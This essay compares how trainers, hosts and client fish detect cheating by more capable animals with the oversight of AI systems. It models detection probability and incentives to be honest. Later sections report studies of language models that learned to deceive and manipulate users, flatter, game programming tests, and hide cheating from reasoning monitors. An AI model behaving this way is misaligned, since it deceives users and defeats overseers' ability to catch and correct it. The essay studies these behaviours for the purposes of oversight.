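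Part of the difference may be that a research laboratory does microscopy more carefully than a busy clinic, leaving fewer cases for the rats to find. Reither and colleagues also point out that the rats had trained mainly on samples with a lot of bacteria, which microscopy detects most easily. The rats may have learned to recognize a strong smell of tuberculosis without learning to recognize a faint one as well.

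Ellis and colleagues found another sign that rewards matter. They studied two groups of 11 rats. Each group had its own set of samples, and each rat sniffed every sample in its set twice. All but one rat were more consistent on samples that the clinics had called positive, the only ones that earned food. Those samples may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the reward rule caused the difference.

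APOPO has changed its rats' training to include more samples with few bacteria. This works because microscopy detects the bacteria in some of these samples, which gives trainers difficult cases with trustworthy labels. A supervisor who can label only part of the work correctly can likewise concentrate training on the hardest cases within that part. The agent may or may not then do well on even harder cases. Researchers have tested this directly on AI models by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

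### Testing animals on planted mines

Trainers of landmine-detecting rats often lack even a weak test of the rat's answers while it works. A rat signals a mine by scratching the ground. On a training field, the staff know where the deactivated mines are and can feed the rat for scratching near one. On a live minefield, nobody knows where the mines are, so the trainers don't feed the rat at all, because they might be rewarding a mistake.

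People have disagreed for decades about how reliable mine-detecting animals are. Kirk (2013), in *In Dogs We Trust?*, describes two research programmes from the 1950s that reached opposite conclusions about whether dogs could find mines. The British programme, under the anatomist Solly Zuckerman, decided that dogs were of no practical use, while the American one, under the parapsychologist J. B. Rhine, thought they could be useful with the right training. Kirk attributes the disagreement largely to how the two men treated the bond between dog and handler, which Zuckerman tried to exclude and Rhine tried to use. When Zuckerman repeated his view in 1982, a man who had commanded a platoon of mine dogs in the Second World War disputed it, citing the fact that he still had both feet. Such evidence may suffer from survivorship bias, because a handler whose dog missed a mine might have been killed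 or maimed.

Organizations now test the animals on planted targets. Before a rat goes to a real minefield, APOPO requires it to find every mine in a 400-square-metre area with no more than one false alarm. Only the head supervisor knows where the mines are, which makes trainers less likely to cue the rat. Outside authorities also run their own tests, and APOPO (2025) reports that 20 of its rats passed one in Cambodia that December.

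A perfect result on a short test is weak evidence that a rat will find every mine. A rat with a 90% chance of finding each mine would still find all the mines in a ten-mine test about 35% of the time (0.9^10). This is one reason to have more than one animal search the same ground.

People can sometimes check the animals on real mines. *Reinforcement for Operational Mine Detection Rats* (Mahoney, Cox and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2010 evaluation in Mozambique in which pairs of rats searched 93,400 square metres and found 41 mines. People then searched the same ground with metal detectors, and the rats' detection accuracy was 100%. But searching everything again takes up much of the time the rats are supposed to save, and metal detectors have trouble with mines that contain little metal.

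### Are planted targets like real ones?

A test on planted mines is informative only if an animal that finds them would also find real ones. The animal may instead be detecting an extra smell on the planted mines, such as that of the person who buried them. For *Environmental Determinants of Landmine Detection by Dogs*, a study in Afghanistan, Sargisson, McLean and colleagues (2012) washed and sterilized 114 mines, handled them with plastic gloves and buried them months before the first test. The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on military dog training (2019) also require buried mines to weather for some time before use. Real mines can be in the ground much longer. *Detection of Buried Landmines in an Active Minefield* describes a field in the Jordan Valley where the mines had been buried for about 57 years.

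A dog's accuracy also depends on conditions on the day. Sargisson and colleagues tested 39 working dogs in five trials over about a year. Their average results correspond to finding roughly 94% of the mines in the best trial, during a drought, and 52% in the worst, after heavy rain. The dogs also did worse with deeper mines and thicker vegetation. A dog that passed its test in dry weather could be much less reliable on the same field a few months later.

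The rain also carried the smell of the mines along drainage channels. Some dogs signalled there, more than two metres from any mine, and the researchers had to count these signals as false alarms. The dogs had probably smelled explosive. A supervisor who knows where every mine is can still mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key records the mine's position and the dog is responding to its smell.

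An animal may learn that finding targets earns a reward only in the test field, even if the targets smell the same elsewhere. Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions*, had rats search one plot without reward and then a second plot where finding a mine earned food. When the plots looked alike, four of five rats continued to find mines in both. The researchers then dug up the surface of the unrewarded plot to resemble ground prepared by a mine-clearing machine. Three of the four remaining rats began missing mines there after 18 to 26 test days, while still finding them in the rewarded plot. A supervisor who checked only the rewarded plot would not have noticed the decline.

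Mahoney and colleagues tried to solve this in a 2013 study by creating targets on the minefield. They left a small bag of TNT touching the ground for 16 hours, then removed it so that only the smell remained. In blind tests within an hour of removal, six rats found the spot in 17 of 18 attempts, compared with four of 18 when the bag had been there only an hour. Trainers could therefore reward a rat for finding such a spot while it searched for real mines. But the researchers warn that a rat might learn to distinguish the spots from mines and respond only to the spots.

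A study of another disease suggests that animals trained on prepared samples can learn something unintended. In *Scent detection of Brucella abortus by African giant pouched rats (Cricetomys ansorgei)*, Mwampashi, Cutright and colleagues (2023) trained rats to detect a bacterium that infects livestock and people. On laboratory cultures like those used in training, the rats had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%. The researchers then introduced bacteria-free plates of blood agar, the jelly on which the bacteria had been grown. The rats falsely flagged about 31% of these plates in the first session and 53% in the second, so they may have learned partly to recognize the jelly.

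When the researchers mixed the bacteria into animal droppings, the rats at first found about a quarter of the contaminated samples. By the third session they found 54%, so they could learn the new task fairly quickly. But the researchers knew which droppings contained bacteria because they had added the bacteria themselves, and they don't know how well the rats would do on droppings from infected animals.

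Wildlife researchers can sometimes use real targets. In *The utility and relative cost of using detection dogs*, researchers looking for a small Australian marsupial released live animals, and dogs then tracked them to their hiding places. A trail that starts at a recent release point may be easier to follow than a wild animal's, however.

Developers make the same assumption when they test an AI system on problems with known answers and then rely on it for problems nobody has solved. The known problems may be easier, or look different enough for the model to recognize them as tests. The tuberculosis laboratory avoids the second difficulty better than a separate training field does, because the samples that can earn a rat food are presented in the same cage and the same kind of pot as the samples nobody is sure about, so the rat could tell them apart only by smell.

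## How trained and free-living animals cheat, and what keeps them honest

Even if a trainer rewards only the right responses, an animal may do something else. Sometimes the reward stops controlling the animal's behaviour, and sometimes the animal finds an easier way to earn the reward. The second case is cheating in a loose sense, even if the animal has no idea what the trainer wanted.

### Trained animals that drift back to instinct

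*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes what went wrong when the Brelands trained animals with food rewards. Their business had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs, shops and television, and they had expected psychology laboratory methods to work almost anywhere.

One display needed a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go of it. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

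Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward. They were eager at first, but over weeks or months pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and didn't earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

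The Brelands call this "instinctive drift". They argue that a learned behaviour can gradually give way to the instincts a species uses to get food. Pigs, for example, root in the ground, and a raccoon's rubbing might take the shell off a crayfish.

The paper gives few figures and describes only some of the Brelands' failures, so we can't tell from it how common drift is. Many animals learned their tasks without trouble. Most of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide did the job, but about 20% ended up dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor. Still, the Brelands needed these displays to work. Animals that drifted also got less food, so drift is hard to explain as a clever way of earning more.

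The Brelands also trained chickens that only had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds to get food. More than half of them scratched vigorously while they waited, and the Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit. In a working day, a chicken might make over 10,000 scratches that did nothing to bring the food. Someone who saw only the finished act would probably conclude that the trainers had rewarded dancing.

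### Reward hacking and Kelly the dolphin

A pig that keeps dropping its coins earns less, whereas reward hacking pays off for the agent.

A popular example of an animal cheating is an anecdote about Kelly, a dolphin at an aquarium in Mississippi. Trainers gave the dolphins fish for bringing them litter from the pool. According to Eveleth's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*, a small piece earned as much fish as a large one. Tim Hoffland, Kelly's former trainer, told Eveleth that Kelly began hiding litter under a rock and bringing it to the trainers in small pieces. They noticed that she often swam straight to the bottom, but they found her hoard only when they drained the pool to replace some glass. In some versions of the story, she tears strips off a single sheet of paper.

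Nobody tested any of this, and Hoffland was recalling a favourite animal he hadn't seen for more than ten years. The hoard is some evidence that Kelly stored litter, but it doesn't show that she had worked out how to get the most fish. Ted Turner, who helps run the resort where she later lived, explains everything she does by what people have rewarded in the past. That would be enough here, because if a small piece gets as much fish as a large one, a dolphin that happens to bring small pieces gets more fish and will tend to do it again.

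The reward rule caused the problem. If any piece earns one fish, a dolphin gets one fish for a whole newspaper and ten for the same newspaper in ten pieces. The trainers could have rewarded weight instead, but then a dolphin could have earned more by bringing stones. Rewarding all the dolphins for a clean pool would have been closer to what the aquarium wanted, but someone would have had to inspect the pool, and a dolphin that did nothing would have been rewarded as much as one that worked.

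Software can exploit a reward rule in the same way. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earned points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

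Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong. Reward hacking is harder to correct when the agent also influences what the supervisor sees.

### Chimpanzees that hide food and themselves

Animals can learn to mislead people if they benefit from it. In 1979, Guy Woodruff and David Premack reported an experiment in which four chimpanzees learned to show a trainer which of two containers held food. The chimpanzees couldn't reach the food themselves, but one trainer shared it with them. A second trainer, who wore a mask, kept any food he found. If a chimpanzee sent him to the empty container, the chimpanzee got the food.

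The chimpanzees treated the two trainers alike for the first 24 trials and took between 60 and 120 trials to start distinguishing them. They gradually gave the masked trainer fewer clues. Two pointed him to the empty container, but only after more than 200 trials.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, say that only two of the four learned even to withhold the information. They also suggest that these chimpanzees may have learned a simple rule and applied it when they saw the mask. Squirrel monkeys in a later experiment probably did use such a rule. They learned to send a competitive trainer to the wrong container, but failed when the food was under the container that was normally empty.

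A chimpanzee that follows such a rule may have no idea what the trainer believes, but the trainer still looks in the wrong place. The chimpanzees were honest with him at first, but two of them learned from the results of their own pointing to mislead him.

Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete with a person for food. The person sat in a booth with a piece on either side and could pull either one out of reach. In one test, the chimpanzees could approach one piece from behind an opaque barrier and the other from behind a transparent window. Eight chimpanzees preferred routes on which the person couldn't see them coming, starting from their first trials, and they sometimes took a longer route to stay hidden. In the trials with the opaque barrier, the person removed the food whichever side they chose, so those trials couldn't have taught them to hide. Other trials in the same session did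 reward hiding, but learning during the test can't easily explain a preference that was there from the start.

Chimpanzees can also take sound into account. Melis (2006) reports that they preferred to reach for contested food through an opaque tunnel in one study and through a silent tunnel in another.

Chimpanzees seem better at keeping food hidden than at hiding it. At a sanctuary in Uganda, 24 chimpanzees could slide pieces of banana under a cover or out into view before a person arrived. For half of them, the person took all the food she could see. For the others, she handed it over. The chimpanzees who expected her to take the food left 73% of the pieces that started out hidden under the cover, compared with 56% for the others. But they were no more likely than the others to cover pieces that started out in view, although they knew how to.

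An agent can deceive its supervisor without saying anything false, by leaving out the one fact that matters. This is easier than lying, and a supervisor who checks only whether the agent's reports are true would miss it.

### Dogs that lead people to the wrong box

In the pointing experiments, people misled dogs. Dogs may do the same to people, although the evidence that they intend to is weak.

*Deceptive-like behaviour in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2017) describes an experiment in which dogs learned that one woman gave them food and another kept it. The dogs then saw their owner put a favourite food in one box, one they liked less in another, and nothing in a third. Each dog led one of the women to a box, and afterwards led its owner to a box. The owner always shared the food, so a dog that led the woman who kept food to the empty box could still get its favourite.

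dvm360's *Are Dogs Less Honest Than We Think?* describes a test of 27 dogs. On both test days, the dogs led the cooperative woman to the favourite food more often than the one time in three expected by chance. They led the competitive woman there about as often as chance on the first day and less often on the second. They may have understood what she would do with the food, but the change between days could also mean that they learned from results.

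In *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues (2025) removed the chance to get the food afterwards. They tested 23 dogs with three boxes hung out of reach. The owner hid sausage in one while the dog watched, then left. Either a cooperative or a competitive woman came in, sat still for a minute while the dog looked back and forth between her and the boxes, and then searched one box. The cooperative woman gave the dog any sausage she found, and the competitive one ate it.

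The dogs indicated the box with the sausage more often to the cooperative woman, and empty boxes more often to the competitive one. But misleading the competitive woman didn't earn them any food, because nobody gave them the sausage she missed. Heberlein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the dogs may have disliked seeing someone else get food when they got none, and may at first have expected their owner to give them the leftover piece.

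The dogs may simply have avoided looking at the box with sausage when the competitive woman was there. They looked towards the three boxes about as often with either woman, so avoiding that box would have shifted some of their looks to the empty ones, whether or not they wanted to mislead her.

Heberlein and colleagues also found that most of the dogs that indicated an empty box to the competitive woman did so in a way that could mislead her. But they counted a dog as misleading her even if it indicated only one empty box, which it could do without any plan. The dogs' choices clearly depended on the partner, but it is unclear whether they meant to deceive her. Heberlein and colleagues leave open how far the dogs understood her intentions.

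Dogs are much less capable than people overall, but in these experiments the dogs had seen where the food went and the women hadn't. An agent that has information its supervisor lacks can mislead the supervisor without being smarter.

### Selecting foxes for tameness

A supervisor can also shape behaviour by deciding which animals breed. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began a fox-breeding experiment in Siberia in 1959, and Lyudmila Trut continued it after his death. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, explains that the researchers scored hundreds of foxes in each generation for tameness and bred from the tamest 10%, using no other criterion. Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left.

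Belyaev expected other changes to follow, because many domesticated species have features such as floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Dugatkin reports that some of the foxes developed floppy ears and curly tails in less than a decade. If selection for tameness caused these changes, selecting for one visible behaviour also changed body parts that seem unrelated to it.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes much of this account. It traces the founding foxes, which Dugatkin describes as effectively wild, to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Breeders there had deliberately selected for white markings, and occasional adult foxes already had floppy ears. A 1922 photograph shows a farm owner holding one of his foxes in his arms.

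Lord and colleagues also compared how common some of the traits were in the two groups of Russian foxes.

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The famous floppy ears were very rare in both groups. White patches and curled tails were much more common in the selected foxes, but a trait can spread by chance in a small breeding population. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the selected group were more likely to have these traits. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, a preliminary study of a few skulls, also found a larger difference between wild and farmed foxes than between the two farmed groups.

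Researchers still disagree about the domestication syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that Lord and colleagues' criteria are too strict and exclude traits that are nearly universal in domesticated animals. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause for the shared traits.

The side effects most plausibly linked to selection are those closely related to tameness. Dugatkin reports that by the fifteenth generation, the selected foxes had about half the stress hormone levels of wild foxes. Lord and colleagues suggest that the selected foxes' breeding season may be longer simply because they are less afraid, since chronic stress limits breeding in captivity.

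The researchers selected for outward behaviour, so they might have bred foxes that were just as frightened but showed it less. The foxes' lower stress hormone levels suggest that they really were calmer. This check was informative partly because the researchers didn't use hormone levels to choose which foxes to breed. Developers who select AI models for good behaviour also need evidence that they don't use for selection, especially if a model can recognize when it is being tested.

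### Cleaner fish that would rather bite

A trainer who discovers cheating can change the reward. Wild animals have to discourage cheating by their partners in other ways, which biologists have studied particularly closely in cleaner fish.

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a small coral reef fish. Other fish, known as its clients, visit it to have their parasites eaten, but the cleaner would rather eat the mucus that protects their skin. Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary showed this in 2003 by offering captive cleaners a choice between parasites and parrotfish mucus. On the reef, however, cleaners eat mostly parasites.

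A client fish often jolts when a cleaner fish bites it, so researchers can count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat without knowing what they ate. Bshary and Grutter found in 2002 that clients that roam over a large area, and can therefore reach several cleaners, usually swim away after being cheated. Clients that stay in a small territory may have access to only one cleaner, and they often chase it. A cleaner tends to treat a client better after being chased. Cleaners also rarely cheat predators, which could eat them.

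These observations left open whether leaving and chasing made cleaners more honest, so in 2005 Bshary and Grutter tested this with plastic plates in place of clients. Each plate held fish flakes and prawn, and the cleaners preferred prawn. A cleaner could eat flakes freely, but when it ate prawn, the researchers either removed the plate or chased the cleaner with it. The cleaners learned to eat more flakes before taking prawn, whichever response they faced. The experiment shows that both responses can make cleaners feed against their preference, although removing a plate is simpler than what real clients do.

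Clients can also choose a cleaner by watching how it treats others. In experiments published in 2006, Bshary and Grutter found that client fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen behaving cooperatively than near one whose behaviour they hadn't seen. Cleaners also learned to eat less of their preferred food when this affected their access to another "client". The pet dogs in Jim and colleagues' reputation study showed no such preference as a group, perhaps because a poor choice harmed them less than a bite harms a client fish.

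A good reputation can also help a cheat. In 2002, Bshary described cleaner fish that stroked small clients with their fins, which brought the cleaners no food, and then bit larger clients that approached after seeing this. The larger clients had accurately observed how the cleaners treated the small ones, but couldn't predict from it how they would be treated themselves.

It is hard to say whether cleaners or clients are more capable overall. In a 2012 comparison, adult cleaners did better than most of the monkeys and apes on a feeding task that resembled choosing between clients. But even a client that would do badly on such a task can feel a bite, so judging the cleaner's work doesn't require much intelligence.

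### When honesty pays

Suppose a partner gains *g* by cheating, and the other side catches the cheating with probability *p*. A partner that is caught loses future benefits worth *V*. An honest partner keeps *V*, while a cheat can expect *g* + (1 − *p*)*V*. Honesty is therefore at least as good for the partner as cheating when *pV* is at least *g*. With *g* = 2 and *V* = 10, *p* must be at least 0.2.

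A more capable partner may be able to lower *p* by cheating in ways that are harder to notice. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss falls from 5 to 1, and cheating becomes worthwhile. The weaker side could try to make the relationship more valuable, but in this example it would have to double *V* to 20, and the partner might then lower *p* further.

Another response is to use a reliable but resource-intensive check on only some of the work. Checking a random 20% would be enough in the original example if the check caught every case of cheating and the partner couldn't tell which work the supervisor would check. This doesn't help if no reliable check exists.

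The condition also assumes that the weaker side will act when it catches a cheat. If it has no other partner, ending the relationship may hurt it more than putting up with some cheating. If *r* is the probability that it ends the relationship after catching a cheat, honesty requires *prV* to be at least *g*.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | *V* | Expected loss from cheating | Honest when *g* = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
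| Detection is fairly good and the threat is certain | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| The partner becomes better at hiding | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | No |
| The relationship becomes more valuable | 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 3 | Yes |
| The weaker side has few alternatives | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 1.25 | No |

If *V* is 10 and the weaker side carries out its threat less than 20% of the time, the stronger side does better by cheating even if it is always caught. Territorial clients partly avoid this problem because they can punish a cleaner by chasing it, without giving up its services. An organization that depends on one AI system would similarly need a way to respond to bad behaviour without abandoning the system.

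Cleaners may also have less reason to protect their reputations when clients have fewer alternatives. Zegni Triki, Bshary and colleagues studied cleaners at Lizard Island in Australia after cyclones and unusually warm water had reduced the cleaner population by about 80%. They reported in 2018 that, in tests, the remaining cleaners did worse than cleaners tested earlier at adjusting to an audience and giving priority to clients that might leave. Less competition for clients is a plausible explanation, but the environmental damage could have affected the fish in other ways.

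False accusations weaken the incentive too. If an honest partner loses *V* with probability *f*, honesty does at least as well as cheating only when (*p* − *f*)*V* is at least *g*. If a supervisor catches 75% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and *V* = 10, cheating increases the expected loss by 6.5. But a supervisor who can't tell good answers from bad flags both equally often, so *p* = *f* and no punishment is severe enough to make honesty the better choice.

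### Language models trained on approval

The calculation fits AI training only loosely. A language model doesn't lose meals when a user leaves, and it may not care about future rewards. During training, the closest equivalent to *V* is the reward the model loses when the supervisor catches it cheating. The model can also learn to cheat without estimating *p* or deciding to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. In a debate, that includes making bad arguments that the judge accepts.

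In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval seemed to make a model more convincing but not more correct. Chandna and colleagues later found bugs in the experiment, so it is now more useful as history than as evidence.

Other researchers have found stronger evidence that training on approval can produce deception. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. One model learned to tell users it had made a booking when the booking had failed. In another experiment, only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest, much as cleaner fish cheat harmless clients more than predators.

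Even if the model had misled every vulnerable user, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have had about a 67% chance of missing them all (0.98^20). The researchers also used another model to filter out bad responses during training, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because language models played the users, the experiments show that training can produce manipulation, but not how often it happens with real people.

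A milder problem appeared in a public product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. It had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

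Punishing visible signs of cheating can make it harder to detect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often described the cheating in its written reasoning. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions, which is encouraging for weak supervisors. But when the researchers also penalized the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, which lowered *p*.

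Rewarding a model for one kind of cheating can also change its other behaviour, and the evidence for this is clearer than for the foxes' ears. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. They reported in November 2025 that the model learned to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage research code and cooperate with malicious users, though the training had rewarded neither.

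When the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. How the model interpreted cheating seems to have mattered, as well as the reward. Further training on ordinary chat conversations made the original model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.

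## How infants, pets and parasites influence more capable animals

A newborn baby can't chase or leave its caregivers the way a client fish can chase or leave a cleaner, but adults still get up several times a night to feed it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks people should aim for a similar position with AI. In August 2025 he told a Las Vegas conference that the only known case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", according to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). He therefore wanted developers to give AI systems maternal instincts. He expected most such systems to keep the instincts even if they could remove them, because they wouldn't want people to die. Magdaleno's *KI als Mutter* (2026) reports that he made the same proposal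 in Tenerife in October 2026, contrasting a caring mother with an obedient assistant.

Other well-known researchers responded within days of the Las Vegas talk. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He wanted to build fixed objectives into AI systems, including empathy and submission to humans, and compared these to animals' instincts and drives.

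Cats, cuckoo chicks and even trees get more capable animals to do things for them, so Hinton's example isn't the only one unless "control" is defined quite narrowly. In each case, it matters what the weaker party acts on and whether it judges the result.

### What a baby can judge

Babies influence adults partly through their looks. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that features such as a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to care for an infant. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by altering photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. Students found the exaggerated faces cuter and said they felt more motivated to look after those babies. However, the students only rated photographs, which takes much less effort than looking after a baby.

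The evidence about crying is more direct. Marc Bornstein and colleagues observed 684 mothers with their babies in 11 countries and reported in 2017 that mothers in every country tended to respond to crying by picking up, holding or talking to the baby. Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede found in 2014 that deer mothers approached a loudspeaker playing the distress calls of other infant mammals, including humans, if the pitch was close enough to a fawn's.

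A baby's cry works because adults are already sensitive to it. The baby judges little more than whether it still feels uncomfortable, and adults can ease the discomfort without giving the baby what it needs. A dummy quiets a hungry baby for a while. In the 19th century, many parents used Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine. The syrup stopped the crying but killed some of the babies. If the end of crying counts as the reward, this was a kind of reward hacking by the more capable party, although most of the parents didn't know what was in the syrup.

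Crying can also provoke an adult to hurt a baby instead of helping. It is a common trigger for shaking, and Ronald Barr and colleagues found in 2006 that hospital admissions for shaken babies rise and fall with age much as crying does, but peak slightly later.

Most parents respond far better than this, and biologists explain their care mainly through shared genes. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when *rB* is greater than *C*. Here *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success. A mother and her baby have an *r* of 0.5. If providing a meal lowers her reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the baby's by 3, *rB* is 1.5 and *C* is 1, so selection favours feeding the baby.

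An AI system shares no genes with people, so its developers would have to make it caring in some other way. Even with shared genes, many animals abandon their young when food is short, and most stop looking after them once the young can manage alone. People under the care of a superintelligent AI might never become able to manage alone.

### Cats that cry while purring

Some pet cats seem to use the same sensitivity to get fed. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues recorded ten cats purring while they were asking their owners for food and at other times. They played the recordings at equal volume to 50 people, who generally judged the food purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat could often tell the two apart, though owners did better.

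The food purrs contained an unusually high-pitched sound, averaging about 380 hertz, similar in pitch to a baby's cry. When the researchers removed only this sound from the recordings, people found the purrs less urgent. McComb and colleagues suggested that cats exploit people's sensitivity to babies. That is plausible, but they measured what people thought of recordings and didn't test whether anyone fed a cat sooner.

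A cat that gets food after purring in a certain way can learn to purr that way more often, without knowing anything about babies. It can also judge the result by seeing whether there is food in the bowl. But the owner chooses the food, and takes the cat to the vet however much it objects.

### Dogs, eye contact and oxytocin

Dogs may influence their owners by looking at them. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants, in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent 30 minutes together. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that gazed longest at their owners and in those owners, but not in hand-reared wolves or their owners. In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose. They concluded that gazing and oxytocin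 reinforce each other, and that this loop developed as dogs and humans evolved together.

Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and found that the owner's sex mattered more than the animal's species. Oxytocin rose in women whether they had been with a dog or a wolf, and 82% of the dog owners were women, compared with 55% of the wolf owners. The difference between men and women narrowly missed statistical significance, so it isn't certain either. The study included only 11 wolves, so even if a wolf's gaze had affected its owner as strongly as a dog's, it would have missed the effect 71% of the time.

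Later experiments often failed to find the rise in oxytocin. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, tested 20 dogs with their female owners and found no overall increase in either the dogs or the owners after 15 minutes of cuddling. *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions* reports no substantial change in 26 dogs, regardless of how strongly the owner was bonded to the dog. The editorial *Oxytocin and Social Behaviour in Dogs and Other (Self-)Domesticated Species* says the field seems biased towards publishing positive results, so the early findings may look stronger than they should.

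A dog's face can affect people regardless of any hormonal effect. Bridget Waller and colleagues reported in 2013 that shelter dogs were adopted sooner if they often raised their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and more like a baby's. The study was small, and people may have been choosing friendlier dogs that also raised their eyebrows more. Even if the expression helps a dog get adopted, the dog doesn't choose which family adopts it.

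### Cuckoo chicks that sound like a whole brood

Impostors can also exploit parental care. A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest and grows much larger than its foster parents. It needs about as much food as a whole brood but can beg with only one mouth.

In 1998, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed how a cuckoo chick gets its foster parents to bring it enough food. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick in reed warblers' nests. Although the chick was about as big as a cuckoo, the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When the researchers also played the calls of a cuckoo chick, or of a whole brood of warblers, the warblers brought as much as a cuckoo gets. A cuckoo chick's rapid calls sound like several hungry chicks. Chicks of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, have bare patches under their wings that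 look like extra open mouths, and their foster parents sometimes try to put food into them.

Cuckoo begging calls don't make every bird bring more food. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played these calls beside the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but the males brought less. The females also brought less when the calls came from cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers. The experiment didn't quite match what happens with a real cuckoo, because the swallows still had their own chicks in the nest and the cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow ones. Still, the result suggests that a signal that controls one host may not control another.

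Some cuckoo chicks can adjust their calls to suit their host. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks, which at first sound like the young of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved them to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, their calls gradually came to resemble those of young thornbills. A chick might manage this simply by repeating whatever calls bring the most food.

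Hosts may keep feeding begging chicks because most of the chicks are their own. Tian and colleagues report that cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 oriental reed warbler nests in the area, or about 17%. If feeding its own chick brings a parent 1.5 units of benefit and uses up 1, as in the earlier example, feeding whatever begs brings an average of 0.83 × 1.5, or about 1.25 units, which is still more than the 1 unit used. The real values are unknown, but a parent can lose many chicks to cuckoos and still do better than one that feeds nothing.

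Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that learning to recognize its own chicks could be dangerous for a warbler, even though being able to recognize them would help it. If the bird learned what its young look like from its first brood, and the only chick in that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Learning to recognize eggs is safer, because some of the host's own eggs are usually still in the nest. A supervisor who learns what good work looks like from examples the agent supplied could similarly learn to reject good work.

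### Caterpillars and acacias that change ants' behaviour

Some species influence their partners chemically. Caterpillars of the Japanese oakblue butterfly produce a sugary liquid that ants drink, and the ants protect them from predators. Masaru Hojo, Naomi Pierce and Kazuki Tsuji reported in 2015 that ants that had drunk the liquid walked less, tended to stay near the caterpillar, and became more aggressive when it pushed out a pair of small tentacles. These ants had lower levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and a drug that reduces dopamine also made ants move less.

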